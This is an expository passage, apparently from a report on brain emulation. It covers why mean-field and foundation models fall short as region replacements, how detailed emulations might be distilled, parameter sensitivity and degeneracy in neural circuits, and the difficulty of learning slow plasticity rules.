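Mean-field equations describe the synapses between populations only by their average number and strength. Shuffling the strengths of the patch's 10 million synapses would erase what the circuit had learned but leave the three equations unchanged.

The average rate also can't show which memory is active. If the patch represents each memory by a different set of 1,000 active neurons, every memory produces the same average activity. Specifying the set takes about 4,700 bits, while a count of the active neurons carries at most 13 bits.

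Giving each set of neurons its own equations works only for a few memories. A neuron usually takes part in several memories, so each combination of memories needs its own group. Two memories give up to four groups: neurons in both, in neither, only in the first, or only in the second. Ten memories can give 1,024 groups with about ten neurons in each, and averages over so few neurons don't describe a group well.

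Adding plasticity to the equations doesn't solve this. The synapses in Sacha's model never change, but Bossard and colleagues describe an approach by Pascal Helson, Etienne Tanré and Romain Veltz that follows the distribution of synaptic strengths as a network learns. So far, it applies to very simple neurons that all connect to one another. A distribution shows how many synapses are strong, but a person's memories depend on which ones are. Mean-field models may be good enough for circuits that set the overall level of activity, such as those that control sleep, but they are a poor choice for a region that stores what someone knows.

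### A network trained on mouse visual cortex

A network trained on recordings can keep the differences between neurons. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, showed videos to 14 awake mice and recorded from about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex. A foundation model is a large network that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to new tasks. This one has four parts:

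- The perspective module works out what the mouse sees on the monitor from the position of its eye.
- The modulation module takes in pupil size and running speed, which indicate how alert the mouse is.
- The core turns the video and these signals into a set of visual features. It has some memory of earlier frames.
- The readout predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at one location in the image.

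The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, with about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. To measure accuracy, they correlated predicted and recorded responses, then divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given how much the neurons' responses vary between repeats. A score of 1 means the model predicts the repeatable part of the response perfectly. On an earlier group's data, the same design scored 25 to 46% higher than the previous best model.

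Models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recording from each of the four new mice to pass a median score of 0.65, while models trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour. At a score of 0.65, a model still explains only about 42% of the variance that a perfect model could.

The model was trained only on natural videos, but it also worked on moving dots, noise patterns and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, it scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of video from the new mouse, while a model trained on that mouse alone again needed over an hour. It reproduced the preferences of individual cells as well. Among the 11% of neurons most selective for the orientation of an edge, the median difference between the preferred angle in the model and in the mouse was 4 degrees.

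The 512 readout weights for each neuron contained some information about anatomy, although the network was never given any. A simple classifier using these weights identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It picked the correct cell type from 11 options 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

### Why it can't go back into a brain

To replace a region in a running emulation, a network has to accept the spikes that arrive from the rest of the brain and send back the right spikes in return. The mouse model does a different job:

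| | Replacement for a region | Mouse model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Spikes on every incoming axon | Video, eye position, pupil size and running speed |
| Output | Spikes, with their timing | Calcium signals, imaged six to seven times per second |
| Cells | Every cell that sends signals out of the region | A sample of excitatory cells in layers 2 to 5 |
| Effect of one cell on another | Through synapses | None |
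| Learning | Changes with experience | Weights fixed after training |

Calcium signals rise when a neuron fires, but they are too slow to show exactly when. With one reading every 150 milliseconds, a surrogate's output to its neighbours can't show whether two spikes arrived together. The sample of cells also leaves out layer 6, which sends signals back to the thalamus, the structure that relays signals from the eye to the cortex.

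More data of the same kind wouldn't add the missing effects between cells, because the model computes each neuron's activity separately, as a weighted sum of the core's features. Silencing one neuron in the model leaves the others unchanged, while in a living cortex they would respond. The model can therefore predict what a neuron does when the mouse sees a tree, but not what happens when another part of the brain excites or suppresses some of the neurons in the region. The mice were also watching passively, so the recordings contain little information about how the cortex behaves when the animal uses what it sees.

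A region inside a working brain also influences its own future input. In the experiment, the living mouse supplied the eye position and pupil size at every moment. In an emulation, the simulated brain would have to supply them, partly in response to what the visual region had just sent. A small error in the region's output could then move the eyes, change the next image and lead to a larger error. A test on recorded inputs can't reveal this kind of error.

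Modellers can't solve the problem by connecting spikes to an internal stage of the network. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the units inside a leading foundation model of neural activity much as a physiologist would examine neurons. They found that its feedforward, recurrent and readout stages represent stimuli in qualitatively different ways. But training never required any stage to match a particular structure between the eye and the cortex, so none offers a natural place to connect a simulated thalamus.

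Other data would help more. Models that forecast a brain's activity from its own recent activity, such as those tested on the zebrafish benchmark ZAPBench, at least take neural signals as input. Experimenters can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and record how the others respond. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such methods now support proposals to measure how neurons affect each other throughout a small nervous system, such as that of *C. elegans*. Recordings of larger brains are still too incomplete. No method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

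Models that predict coarser signals cover more of the brain but are further from being usable replacements for the parts they cover. TRIBE v2, a 2026 model that Bossard and colleagues discuss, predicts functional MRI responses to video, sound and text across people and tasks. It outputs a blood-oxygen signal, which no neuron receives as input. They consider such models useful for prediction and as a benchmark for mechanistic models, but not as replacements for them.

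### Distilling an emulation

A detailed emulation would remove the recording problem, because a modeller could read every spike in it. The modeller could also save its state, restart it many times from that state, and change one input or silence one neuron on each run. No experimenter can do that with a living brain. If the emulation already worked, region-by-region distillation could proceed as follows:

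1. Run the emulation in many situations and log the spikes that enter and leave each region.
2. Train a smaller network for each region to produce the logged output from the logged input.
3. Put one trained network into the emulation in place of its region, while the rest stays detailed.
4. Log the new inputs that the network now receives, use the detailed region to calculate the correct outputs, and train the network further on them.
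5. Repeat until all the chosen regions have replacements.

The fourth step deals with the feedback problem. When a slightly wrong output from the network changes what the rest of the brain does, the network soon receives inputs that were not in the original log. The modeller can use the detailed version of the region, which is still available, to find the correct output for each new input.

Researchers have so far distilled much smaller systems. Surrogates for single neurons, for example, are distilled from detailed cell models. Martin Breyton and colleagues trained a network on a simulated population of spiking neurons to predict how the population's average firing rate and voltage would change. The network reproduced a chaotic regime that was absent from its training data. But it outputs only those two averages, so, like any mean-field model, it cannot capture individual memories.

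A modeller who can't divide the brain into regions, or doesn't have access to the spikes inside it, has to train the student network on behaviour alone. The network would receive what the emulated person sees and hears, and learn to produce the same speech and movements. It would have to develop its own internal organisation using only the errors in its final output. Training region by region would instead give each region its own error to correct, and modellers could train all the regions in parallel.

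### How much information each signal carries

Behaviour also carries far less information per second than the brain's spikes do. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured speech in 17 languages and found an average of about 39 bits per second. A neuron that fires once per second on average, with spike times recorded to the nearest millisecond, can carry at most 11.4 bits per second. The third column below shows how long each signal would take to deliver 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, which is 100 bits for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses.

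| Signal | Bits per second, at most | Time to deliver 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | 14 million years |
| Spikes of a million neurons | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 47 years |
| Spikes of all 86 billion neurons | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | 4.8 hours |

Speech is only part of behaviour. But even if gestures, tone of voice and other movements raised the information rate a thousandfold, recording a million neurons would still provide about 300 times as much information as behaviour. Calcium imaging has already recorded roughly a million cortical neurons in mice, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, although its slow signals carry less information than assumed in the table.

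The times in the table are lower limits, because neurons repeat much of what other neurons signal and some synapses may hardly affect any spikes during the recording. So a 4.8-hour log of the whole brain would not be enough to recover every synapse.

However, a student network may not need that much information, because it could start from what people have in common and learn only how one person differs. The mouse model did something similar when it reused a core trained on eight other animals. A language model already contains a great deal about how people in general talk and reason. Training on behaviour could therefore take less than 14 million years, but the student, like the model trained on a diary, would lack whatever the person had never expressed. Someone who talked for an hour a day for 50 years would produce about 320 megabytes of information at 39 bits per second, compared with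 2 petabytes for the synapses.

### How small the student could be

Even with unlimited data, the student might not be much smaller than the region it replaces. For example, a region might have a million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, or 2 billion synapses in total, with a million axons coming in and a million going out. A network that connected every input directly to every output would have a trillion weights, 500 times the number of synapses in the region. If the signals passed through a middle layer of 1,000 units, the network would have 2 billion weights, as many as the region has synapses. To save storage, the modeller would need a middle layer narrower than 1,000 units, or a sparse network like the brain's.

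The saving depends on how many independent signals pass through a region at any moment. If a hundred numbers can describe them, the network needs a tenth as many weights as the region has synapses. If the region has tens of thousands of independent signals, a network of this design would need more storage than the detailed model. Recordings made during simple tasks can make neurons look redundant, and may also make the number of independent signals look smaller than it is.

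The 2026 LessWrong essay comparing the cost of emulations with that of AI systems takes the gap between the detailed simulation and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a sign that large savings might be possible, but it could not put useful limits on how much distillation would save. This uncertainty seems justified, since nobody has distilled even a small region of a mammal's brain and measured both the saving and the loss in accuracy.

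### Seconds of behaviour and months of learning

Over a few seconds, most of a brain's long-term connections stay nearly the same, so a student has to learn a fixed relationship between the current state, the input and the response. One day of emulated life provides 28,800 separate three-second examples, while the same number of one-month examples would take 2,400 years. A hundred emulations running at five times real time would need almost five years to produce them, using 20,000 H100s each, or two million in total.

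Wang and Aimone note that plasticity takes from seconds to months, with the slowest changes coming from new neurons and restructured synapses. A modeller could try to avoid long runs by training the student on how a region changes over a few minutes, then applying the learned rule repeatedly. This works only if those few minutes include every process that matters. A process that depends on a night's sleep, or on stress that builds up over weeks, would hardly show in such short samples.

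The student also needs its own way to learn. In a detailed emulation, the same plasticity rule can act on every synapse of a given type. A distilled region has no synapses for the rule to act on, so its training must also cover how its own weights or memory values should change with experience. Matching the region's responses on one day doesn't ensure this, because two networks can respond identically that day and still change differently after the same conversation.

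Slow changes are also hard to see in behaviour. Suppose that 200 conversations each raise the chance that someone will say yes to a political question by 0.2 percentage points, for a total shift of 40 points. Even if a modeller questioned the emulation 125,000 times before one of these conversations and 125,000 times after it, restoring its saved state each time, the shift in its yes-or-no answers would be no larger than the typical sampling error. The modeller could see the synaptic changes in the detailed emulation after one run, but would still have to translate them into changes in the student.

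The essay's guess is that copying the next few seconds of behaviour would not take many more resources than creating the emulation. It expresses much less confidence that anyone could distil months or years of behaviour in a reasonable time. It also raises a moral objection to trying, because collecting the training data could mean running an emulated person through years of experience.

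## Finding out which parameters matter

Anyone who simplifies a brain model has to decide which of its parameters to keep. Parameters are the numbers that describe the brain itself, such as the strength of a synapse or the maximum conductance of a channel. They stay fixed or change slowly, while voltages vary from moment to moment. Modellers can calculate how strongly each parameter affects a model's outputs. In many biological models, a few combinations of parameters have large effects and the rest have very small ones. But a combination that has almost no effect under some conditions can have a large effect under others.

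### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's outputs change when its parameters change slightly. The modeller calculates the derivative of every output with respect to every parameter and arranges the results in a matrix J, with one row per output and one column per parameter. If δ is a list of small parameter changes, the outputs change by about Jδ. The sum of the squares of those changes is

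δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

Each eigenvector of JᵀJ is a combination of parameter changes, and its eigenvalue is the squared change in the outputs for a unit change in that combination. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, the combination can change a lot without visibly affecting the outputs. The modeller can then fix it at any convenient value and have one fewer parameter.

For example, take a model with two parameters, a and b, and two outputs:

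y1 = a + b

y2 = 0.001(a − b)

The rows of J are (1, 1) and (0.001, −0.001), so JᵀJ has 1.000001 on its diagonal and 0.999999 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2, for changes that raise a and b together, and 0.000002, for changes that raise one and lower the other by the same amount. With a = 3 and b = 1, the outputs are 4 and 0.002. Raising both parameters by 0.1 adds 0.2 to y1. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 leaves y1 unchanged and adds 0.0002 to y2. One parameter, s = a + b, therefore seems enough. A reduced model with y1 = s and y2 = 0 is wrong by only 0.002.

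Now suppose the conditions change so that y2 = a − b. Both eigenvalues are now 2, and the correct value of y2 is 2, but the reduced model still gives 0. The modeller can't fix this by changing the formula for y2, because the reduced model can't distinguish this case from a = 1 and b = 3, which also gives s = 4 but should give y2 = −2.

Similarly, if two cells always fire together and each has a synapse on the same neuron, recordings determine only the sum of the two synapses' strengths. A modeller could merge the synapses without losing accuracy until the animal encounters something that makes only one of the cells fire.

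*The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of this problem that affects the choice of experiments. Different mechanisms matter in different experiments, so when a researcher picks experiments that complement each other, the results may depend on a detail that the model leaves out. The model then fits the combined data badly, even though it fitted the earlier data well.

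The calculation is also very large for a brain. With 170 trillion synapses and one parameter each, JᵀJ would have about 3 × 10²⁸ entries, far too many to store. But some algorithms can find the largest eigenvalues without building the matrix, and the parameter combinations that don't correspond to those eigenvalues are candidates for removal. Some newer simulators also support automatic differentiation, which calculates the derivatives of one output with respect to every parameter in a single backward pass.

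The choice of outputs is important because every parameter of a chaotic network seems to matter if the outputs are exact voltages a few seconds later. Firing rates and behaviour are more useful outputs, but a modeller who uses them has already assumed that exact spike times are unimportant.

### How common small eigenvalues are

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) did this calculation in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* for 17 published models, which have from about ten to more than 200 parameters each. The models cover processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling inside cells. One describes a receptor for the transmitter acetylcholine, but none describes a whole neuron or a neural circuit. The researchers used the amount of every type of molecule over time as outputs, in nearly all the experimental conditions the original modellers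 had considered. They compared percentage changes in the parameters because the parameters have different units.

In 16 of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The change in the outputs scales with the square root of the eigenvalue, so the least sensitive combination of parameters in these models has to move more than 1,000 times as far as the most sensitive one to have the same effect. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy.

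The eigenvalues in each model were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between combinations that matter and combinations that don't. How far a model can be simplified therefore depends on how much error the modeller will tolerate. Suppose a model has 48 parameters and its eigenvalues span six powers of ten, with about eight in each. A modeller who accepts output errors ten times as large can raise the eigenvalue cutoff by two powers of ten and drop about 16 more combinations.

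Most of the combinations also involve many parameters, so a modeller can rarely use a small eigenvalue to identify a particular channel or reaction to delete. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that the eigenvectors may not be a useful guide to reducing a model. A non-physical replacement might avoid this problem, since its internal variables can correspond to combinations of parameters instead of individual parts.

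Sloppiness also affects how precisely researchers need to measure a system. Kevin Brown and colleagues had earlier built a 48-parameter model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, and fitted all the parameters at once to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The model then predicted how the cells would respond to a stimulus when one signalling pathway was inactive. Only 24 of the parameters affect that prediction. Gutenkunst and colleagues compared this prediction with one a modeller could make by measuring those 24 parameters directly.

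| What the modeller has | Uncertainty in the parameters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters fitted together to 68 data points | More than a factor of 50 for each | Tight |
| Direct measurements of all 24 relevant parameters | 25% either way | Tight |
| Direct measurements of 23, and an estimate of one | 25% for most, a factor of 1,000 for one | Probably useless |

Leaving any one of about 18 of the 24 parameters unmeasured could spoil the prediction in this way, so a modeller who measured almost everything very precisely could still get a useless model. This is a reason to fit a brain model to recorded activity rather than assemble it from separate measurements of channels and synapses.

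The fitted model worked in a new condition even though none of its parameters was known well, so a new condition doesn't always expose the undetermined combinations. To check whether it does, a modeller can collect many parameter sets that fit the data and compare their predictions. In the example with a and b, the pairs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all give y1 = 4, so that prediction is the same whichever pair is correct. Under the changed condition they give 2, 0 and −2 for y2, so the data don't determine y2. This check works only if the full model includes the mechanism that becomes important in the new condition. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fit well and still be wrong, for example when one pathway in the model reproduces the combined effect of two in the cell.

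An eigenvalue calculation also covers only small changes around one set of parameter values. Kent, Neumann and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Can We Learn from Global Sensitivity Analysis of Biochemical Systems?* that a different starting set can give different results, so they sampled a wide range of values in five models. People's brains differ, so a parameter that seems unimportant in one person's emulation might matter in another's.

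For brains, researchers can at least measure how many independent patterns the activity contains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives estimates of about 30 for the worm *C. elegans*, or 10% of its number of neurons, and hundreds for zebrafish. Extrapolated estimates for mice range from 10,000 to a million. One suggested reason for this wide range is that some recordings captured spontaneous activity and others responses to sensory input. The method ranks patterns by how much they vary, so it can rank an important pattern low if that pattern varies little, like y2 in the original example.

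### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Biologists call a system degenerate when very different parameter values produce the same behaviour. The best-studied case is the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters, which Marder works on. Part of this circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, searched for all the ways a simplified version of this circuit could produce the rhythm. They used one model neuron for the pacemaker cells and one for each of two groups of follower cells, called LP and PY. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mixture of channels, which gives 150 combinations. Four of the circuit's seven synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could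 each take six, which gives 135,000 combinations. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of its average across the lobsters.

| Circuits | Number | Share of all circuits |
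|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features within 10% of one chosen circuit | 633 | 0.003% |

Identifying one circuit in this collection takes about 24 bits of information, and knowing that it produces a normal rhythm provides only 5.5 of them. Even among the 633 close matches, most synapses ranged from absent or very weak to extremely strong.

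Some parameters did matter. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the 452,516 successful circuits, while the other synapses ranged up to 100 nanosiemens. It is also weak in real animals. The rhythm's speed depended mostly on which version of the pacemaker the circuit had. A modeller who wanted only a normal rhythm could therefore focus on a few properties and choose the rest fairly freely, as long as the whole set was balanced.

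A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested 100 sets of parameters that all produced similar rhythms in a modified version of this model. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels. This is inconvenient for brain emulation, because a wiring diagram shows synapses but little about which channels each neuron has. The result may not apply to a circuit that stores memories, because such a circuit also has to preserve its pattern of synaptic strengths.

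The simulations show which circuits could work, but animals may not have all of them. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that real circuits vary this widely. Measurements in crabs support a weaker version of that conclusion. Marder's (2018) lecture abstract, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, gives a two- to sixfold variation in many of the circuit's important parameters, far less than the range of synaptic strengths in the simulations. Even so, a twofold difference in a channel would be a serious mistake in an emulation if the other channels didn't compensate.

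### Why averages can fail

Researchers often measure different parameters in different animals and put the averages into one model. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, showed how this can go wrong. They measured three types of potassium channel in the same identified neuron in 22 crabs and found that conductances varied three- to fourfold between crabs. They then built 2,000 model neurons with random conductances for five types of channel. Of these, 164 fired bursts of one spike.

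The researchers averaged the conductances of those 164 neurons and built a new neuron with the averages. It fired three spikes per burst. They also built 500 neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% of these fired single spikes.

The reason lies mainly in two of the five conductances. To fire a second spike, the neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start it and enough potassium conductance to recover from the first, so it fires single spikes if either conductance is low. On a graph with sodium on one axis and potassium on the other, the single-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis. Their average falls between the arms, where both conductances are high enough for more spikes. A researcher has to measure both conductances in the same cell to see the L, because measuring sodium in one group of cells and potassium in another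 would show only that both tend to be low.

Averaging sometimes works. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged the neurons that fired two spikes per burst, the resulting neuron also fired two, and the same was true for higher numbers of spikes. But modellers can't assume that averaging will work for a new cell type, and whole-brain models depend on it because nobody has measured most neurons individually. Mean-field models carry the same risk because they describe each population by one typical cell.

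Combining data from different individuals can cause the same problem at the level of a circuit. Two animals may both behave normally even though one has strong synapses and less excitable neurons, while the other has weak synapses and more excitable neurons. A model that combines the first animal's strong synapses with the second's more excitable neurons might be far too active. Zanichelli and colleagues report that datasets with both the wiring and the activity of the same individual are exceptionally rare.

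### Differences that appear under stress

Circuits that look identical under normal conditions can respond differently when conditions change. In experiments Marder describes, researchers changed the temperature, acidity and potassium concentration around the crab's pyloric circuit. All the animals coped well with large changes. Under extreme changes, the rhythm broke down differently from one animal to another, though it had looked normal in all of them before.

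This is the biological counterpart of the change from y2 = 0.001(a − b) to y2 = a − b. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, a study of the same circuit, explains that such hidden differences are to be expected because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has independent features, so many sets of parameters must lead to the same output. Modellers can also use these differences, because a well-chosen disturbance reveals parameters that normal activity doesn't. In a network of oscillating neurons, for example, injecting a brief current can shift the timing of the rhythm, and the size of the shift reveals how strongly individual neurons are connected.

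Prinz and colleagues suggest that neuromodulators could narrow down the possible circuits in a similar way, since a real circuit has to keep working when these chemicals alter its neurons and synapses. But several tests may still leave many candidates. If each of ten tests ruled out half of the remaining circuits, about 440 of the original 452,516 would be left.

Modellers can also search directly for all the parameter sets that fit a recording. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* trains a neural network on many simulations to estimate how probable each parameter set is, given the data. The paper applies this method to a 31-parameter model of the crab circuit. The rhythm was robust to some parameter changes and highly sensitive to others, which a single best-fitting set would not have shown. A modeller could choose the next experiment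 by looking for a condition in which the fitting sets predict different results.

Models that keep some of the biology may need fewer such tests. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared standard recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another, with recurrent networks under biological constraints. The constrained networks better predicted what happens when an experimenter uses light to switch neurons on or off. This is evidence against dropping the physics entirely, at least when the recordings used for training contain few disturbances.

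### What wiring and recordings determine together

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through which synapses, but it leaves many properties of the neurons unknown. Suppose neuron 1 multiplies its input by an unknown number g1 and sends the result to neuron 2, which multiplies it by g2. If the input is 1 and neuron 2's output is 6, the gains could be 2 and 3, or 3 and 2. Neither the wiring nor recordings from neuron 2 can distinguish these cases. The difference matters if neuron 1 also sends signals to a third neuron, which would receive 2 in one case and 3 in the other. A single recording from neuron 1 would be enough to determine both gains.

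Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem for whole networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They used one simulated network, the teacher, in place of the real brain. They then trained a student network, which had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, to reproduce the teacher's activity. The wiring was often not enough to determine the activity, even when the network performed a specific task. Training the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could make it match the activity of unrecorded neurons too. Their theory can identify which neurons would be most informative to record.

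This helps with larger brains, where we can't record every neuron. According to Schons, the largest recordings with single-cell resolution cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in *C. elegans*, 2% in a mouse and 1% in a fruit fly. But the students in this theory had the large advantage of sharing the teacher's exact wiring. A connectome of a real brain contains errors, and real neurons may have slow processes or chemical signals that the model leaves out. This makes it less certain that a student will match the unrecorded neurons, and it can match them during one task but not another.

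Models of the fruit fly suggest that modellers can sometimes predict much of a circuit's activity from its wiring alone. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, such networks accurately predict neural responses in dozens of experimental conditions with a handful of free parameters. A modeller can keep the parameters few by giving all cells of one type the same properties. This seems to work well for the fly's visual system, but it relies on the kind of averaging that failed for the single-spike neurons.

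In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled much more of the fly's brain, with over 127,000 neurons. The model's results agreed with what biologists already knew about the circuits for feeding and grooming. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends this approach to the nerve cord, which controls the fly's body, and reports behaviour from an untrained network.

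A connectome also predicted activity correctly in a zebrafish. *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior* (2024) presents a model built directly from the reconstructed wiring of a part of the brainstem involved in eye movements. The model predicted how individual cells would respond to eye position, and calcium imaging confirmed the predictions statistically. The behaviour is simple, and the researchers knew in advance which quantity the circuit should represent. For most of a mammal's brain, researchers would also have to work out what each circuit represents.

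How much wiring detail a model needs also depends on which output the modeller wants to preserve. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) describes a model of a fly larva's brain in which the number and strength of connections determined the overall response. The exact wiring determined where inputs went and which patterns of activity arose in the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory. A modeller who judged a simplified model by its overall response could therefore discard the exact wiring, see little change, and miss the disrupted activity in the mushroom body.

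To find out which biological details a faithful emulation needs, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and flies, and collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals. They also want researchers to disturb neurons directly, because passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters.

### When complete data are not enough

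A complete record of a system's wiring and activity may not reveal what its parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502 chip. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could read the state of each one at every moment, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

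In one test, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three from starting. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program might use, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

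Deleting all 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary would also be a mistake. The test covered only the start of each game, so some of them may be essential later or in other programs. Others may back each other up, so that the chip can lose either one but not both. Removing transistors one at a time tests none of the roughly 1.2 million pairs among them. Sensitivity analysis takes combinations into account, but only for small changes. In a brain, where many neurons may carry overlapping signals, single removals would probably make even more parts look unnecessary.

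Other methods produced results that were partly right or hard to interpret. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular images, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions of the chip correctly showed that the registers, where the chip stores numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but these matches don't explain how the chip carries out a program.

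Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain isn't much like a processor, and they list many of the differences. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, evolution shaped the brain very differently from how engineers designed the chip, and brain regions may be more specialised, which would make the responses of single neurons more informative. They also concede that they tested only a narrow range of activity. Removing transistors might have revealed more about what each one does if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. But they think the chip should have been easier to analyse than a brain, because it has only one type of component and no noise, and experimenters can measure or change anything in it.

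The zebrafish and fly models are a better reply to the microprocessor study, because they show that wiring and recordings can lead to correct predictions about a circuit, especially when researchers already have a good idea of what it does. So the study shows that the methods can produce results that look convincing to someone who has no independent way of checking them, but not that the methods fail on brains in general.

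Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip without understanding it, because the wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to run the games accurately. But the simulation is too slow to play them for any reasonable length of time. Ordinary emulators run the same games at full speed on a home computer. They can skip the transistors because their programmers can look up what each of the chip's instructions does. None of the methods Jonas and Kording tried recovered the list of instructions from the chip's activity.

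## Testing whether anything important was lost

Nobody has a specification for the brain, so a modeller who replaces part of it with a simpler model has to find the mistakes by testing. Most tests last seconds or minutes. A simplified model can pass all of them and still learn the wrong things over a month, or fail in a situation that comes up once a year.

### Changes that are slower than the tests

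Most models of whole nervous systems keep the strength of every synapse fixed. In a living brain, several processes alter the connections or how neurons respond to them:

| Process | Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term plasticity | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | How much transmitter a synapse has ready to release |
| Long-term plasticity | Minutes to hours | The strength of a synapse |
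| Structural plasticity | Days to weeks | Which neurons connect |
| Neuromodulation | Seconds to hours, or longer for hormones | How strongly whole populations respond, and how readily their synapses change |

A surrogate can learn short-term plasticity from a few seconds of activity, because synapses weaken and recover many times in that period. Long-term plasticity is barely visible over so short a time. If a synapse becomes 50% stronger over half an hour, it changes by only about 0.1% in four seconds, which is far smaller than the variation in its effect from one spike to the next. Training adjusts the surrogate to reduce its prediction error, and ignoring such a small change adds almost nothing to that error.

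Many surrogates also have nowhere to store a slow change. The model in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) predicts activity across a zebrafish's brain from the previous four seconds. It can take into account a fright from ten minutes ago only if the effects still show in those four seconds. Its predictions improve with a longer history. This suggests four seconds leave out something useful, although a longer window also helps average out noise.

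A neuron's surrogate can also miss the effects of neuromodulators such as dopamine, because its inputs are spikes at the neuron's synapses and dopamine often reaches a neuron by spreading through the fluid around it. If the dopamine level stayed constant in the training data, the surrogate learns how the cell responds at that level. If the level varied and nobody recorded it, the surrogate learns an average response, and the variation looks like part of the noise floor. Adding an input for dopamine would require recordings of it, but researchers can so far track neuromodulators only sparsely, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

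A detailed physical model with fixed synapses has the same gap. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, according to a guess in the 2026 LessWrong essay on the cost of emulations. Equations for long-term plasticity exist, but modellers fitted them to artificial patterns of laboratory stimulation, and nobody knows whether they hold for natural activity. This is hard to check because the microscopes that can resolve a synapse in intact brain tissue work only on dead tissue, so they show each synapse only once. Experimenters can repeatedly measure neurons in a dish, but those neurons may not change as they would in a brain.

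The essay argues that errors in these rules would matter more than errors in the fast dynamics. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original person on a long course of some drug, with altered learning and moods. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Benzodiazepines work by strengthening fast inhibitory currents, so their effect on memory shows that changing the fast dynamics can also disrupt learning.

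### What it would cost to measure the rules

To learn how neurons change, researchers could grow neurons of a known type from stem cells, stimulate them under known chemical conditions, wait for a set time, and then preserve them and read out their molecular state. The readout kills the neuron, so each measurement gives the result at only one moment. The essay estimates what a one-year programme would cost:

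| Measurements | Microscopes | Cell-culture systems | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | $100 million |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5 to 10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | 50,000 | $0.5 to 1 trillion |

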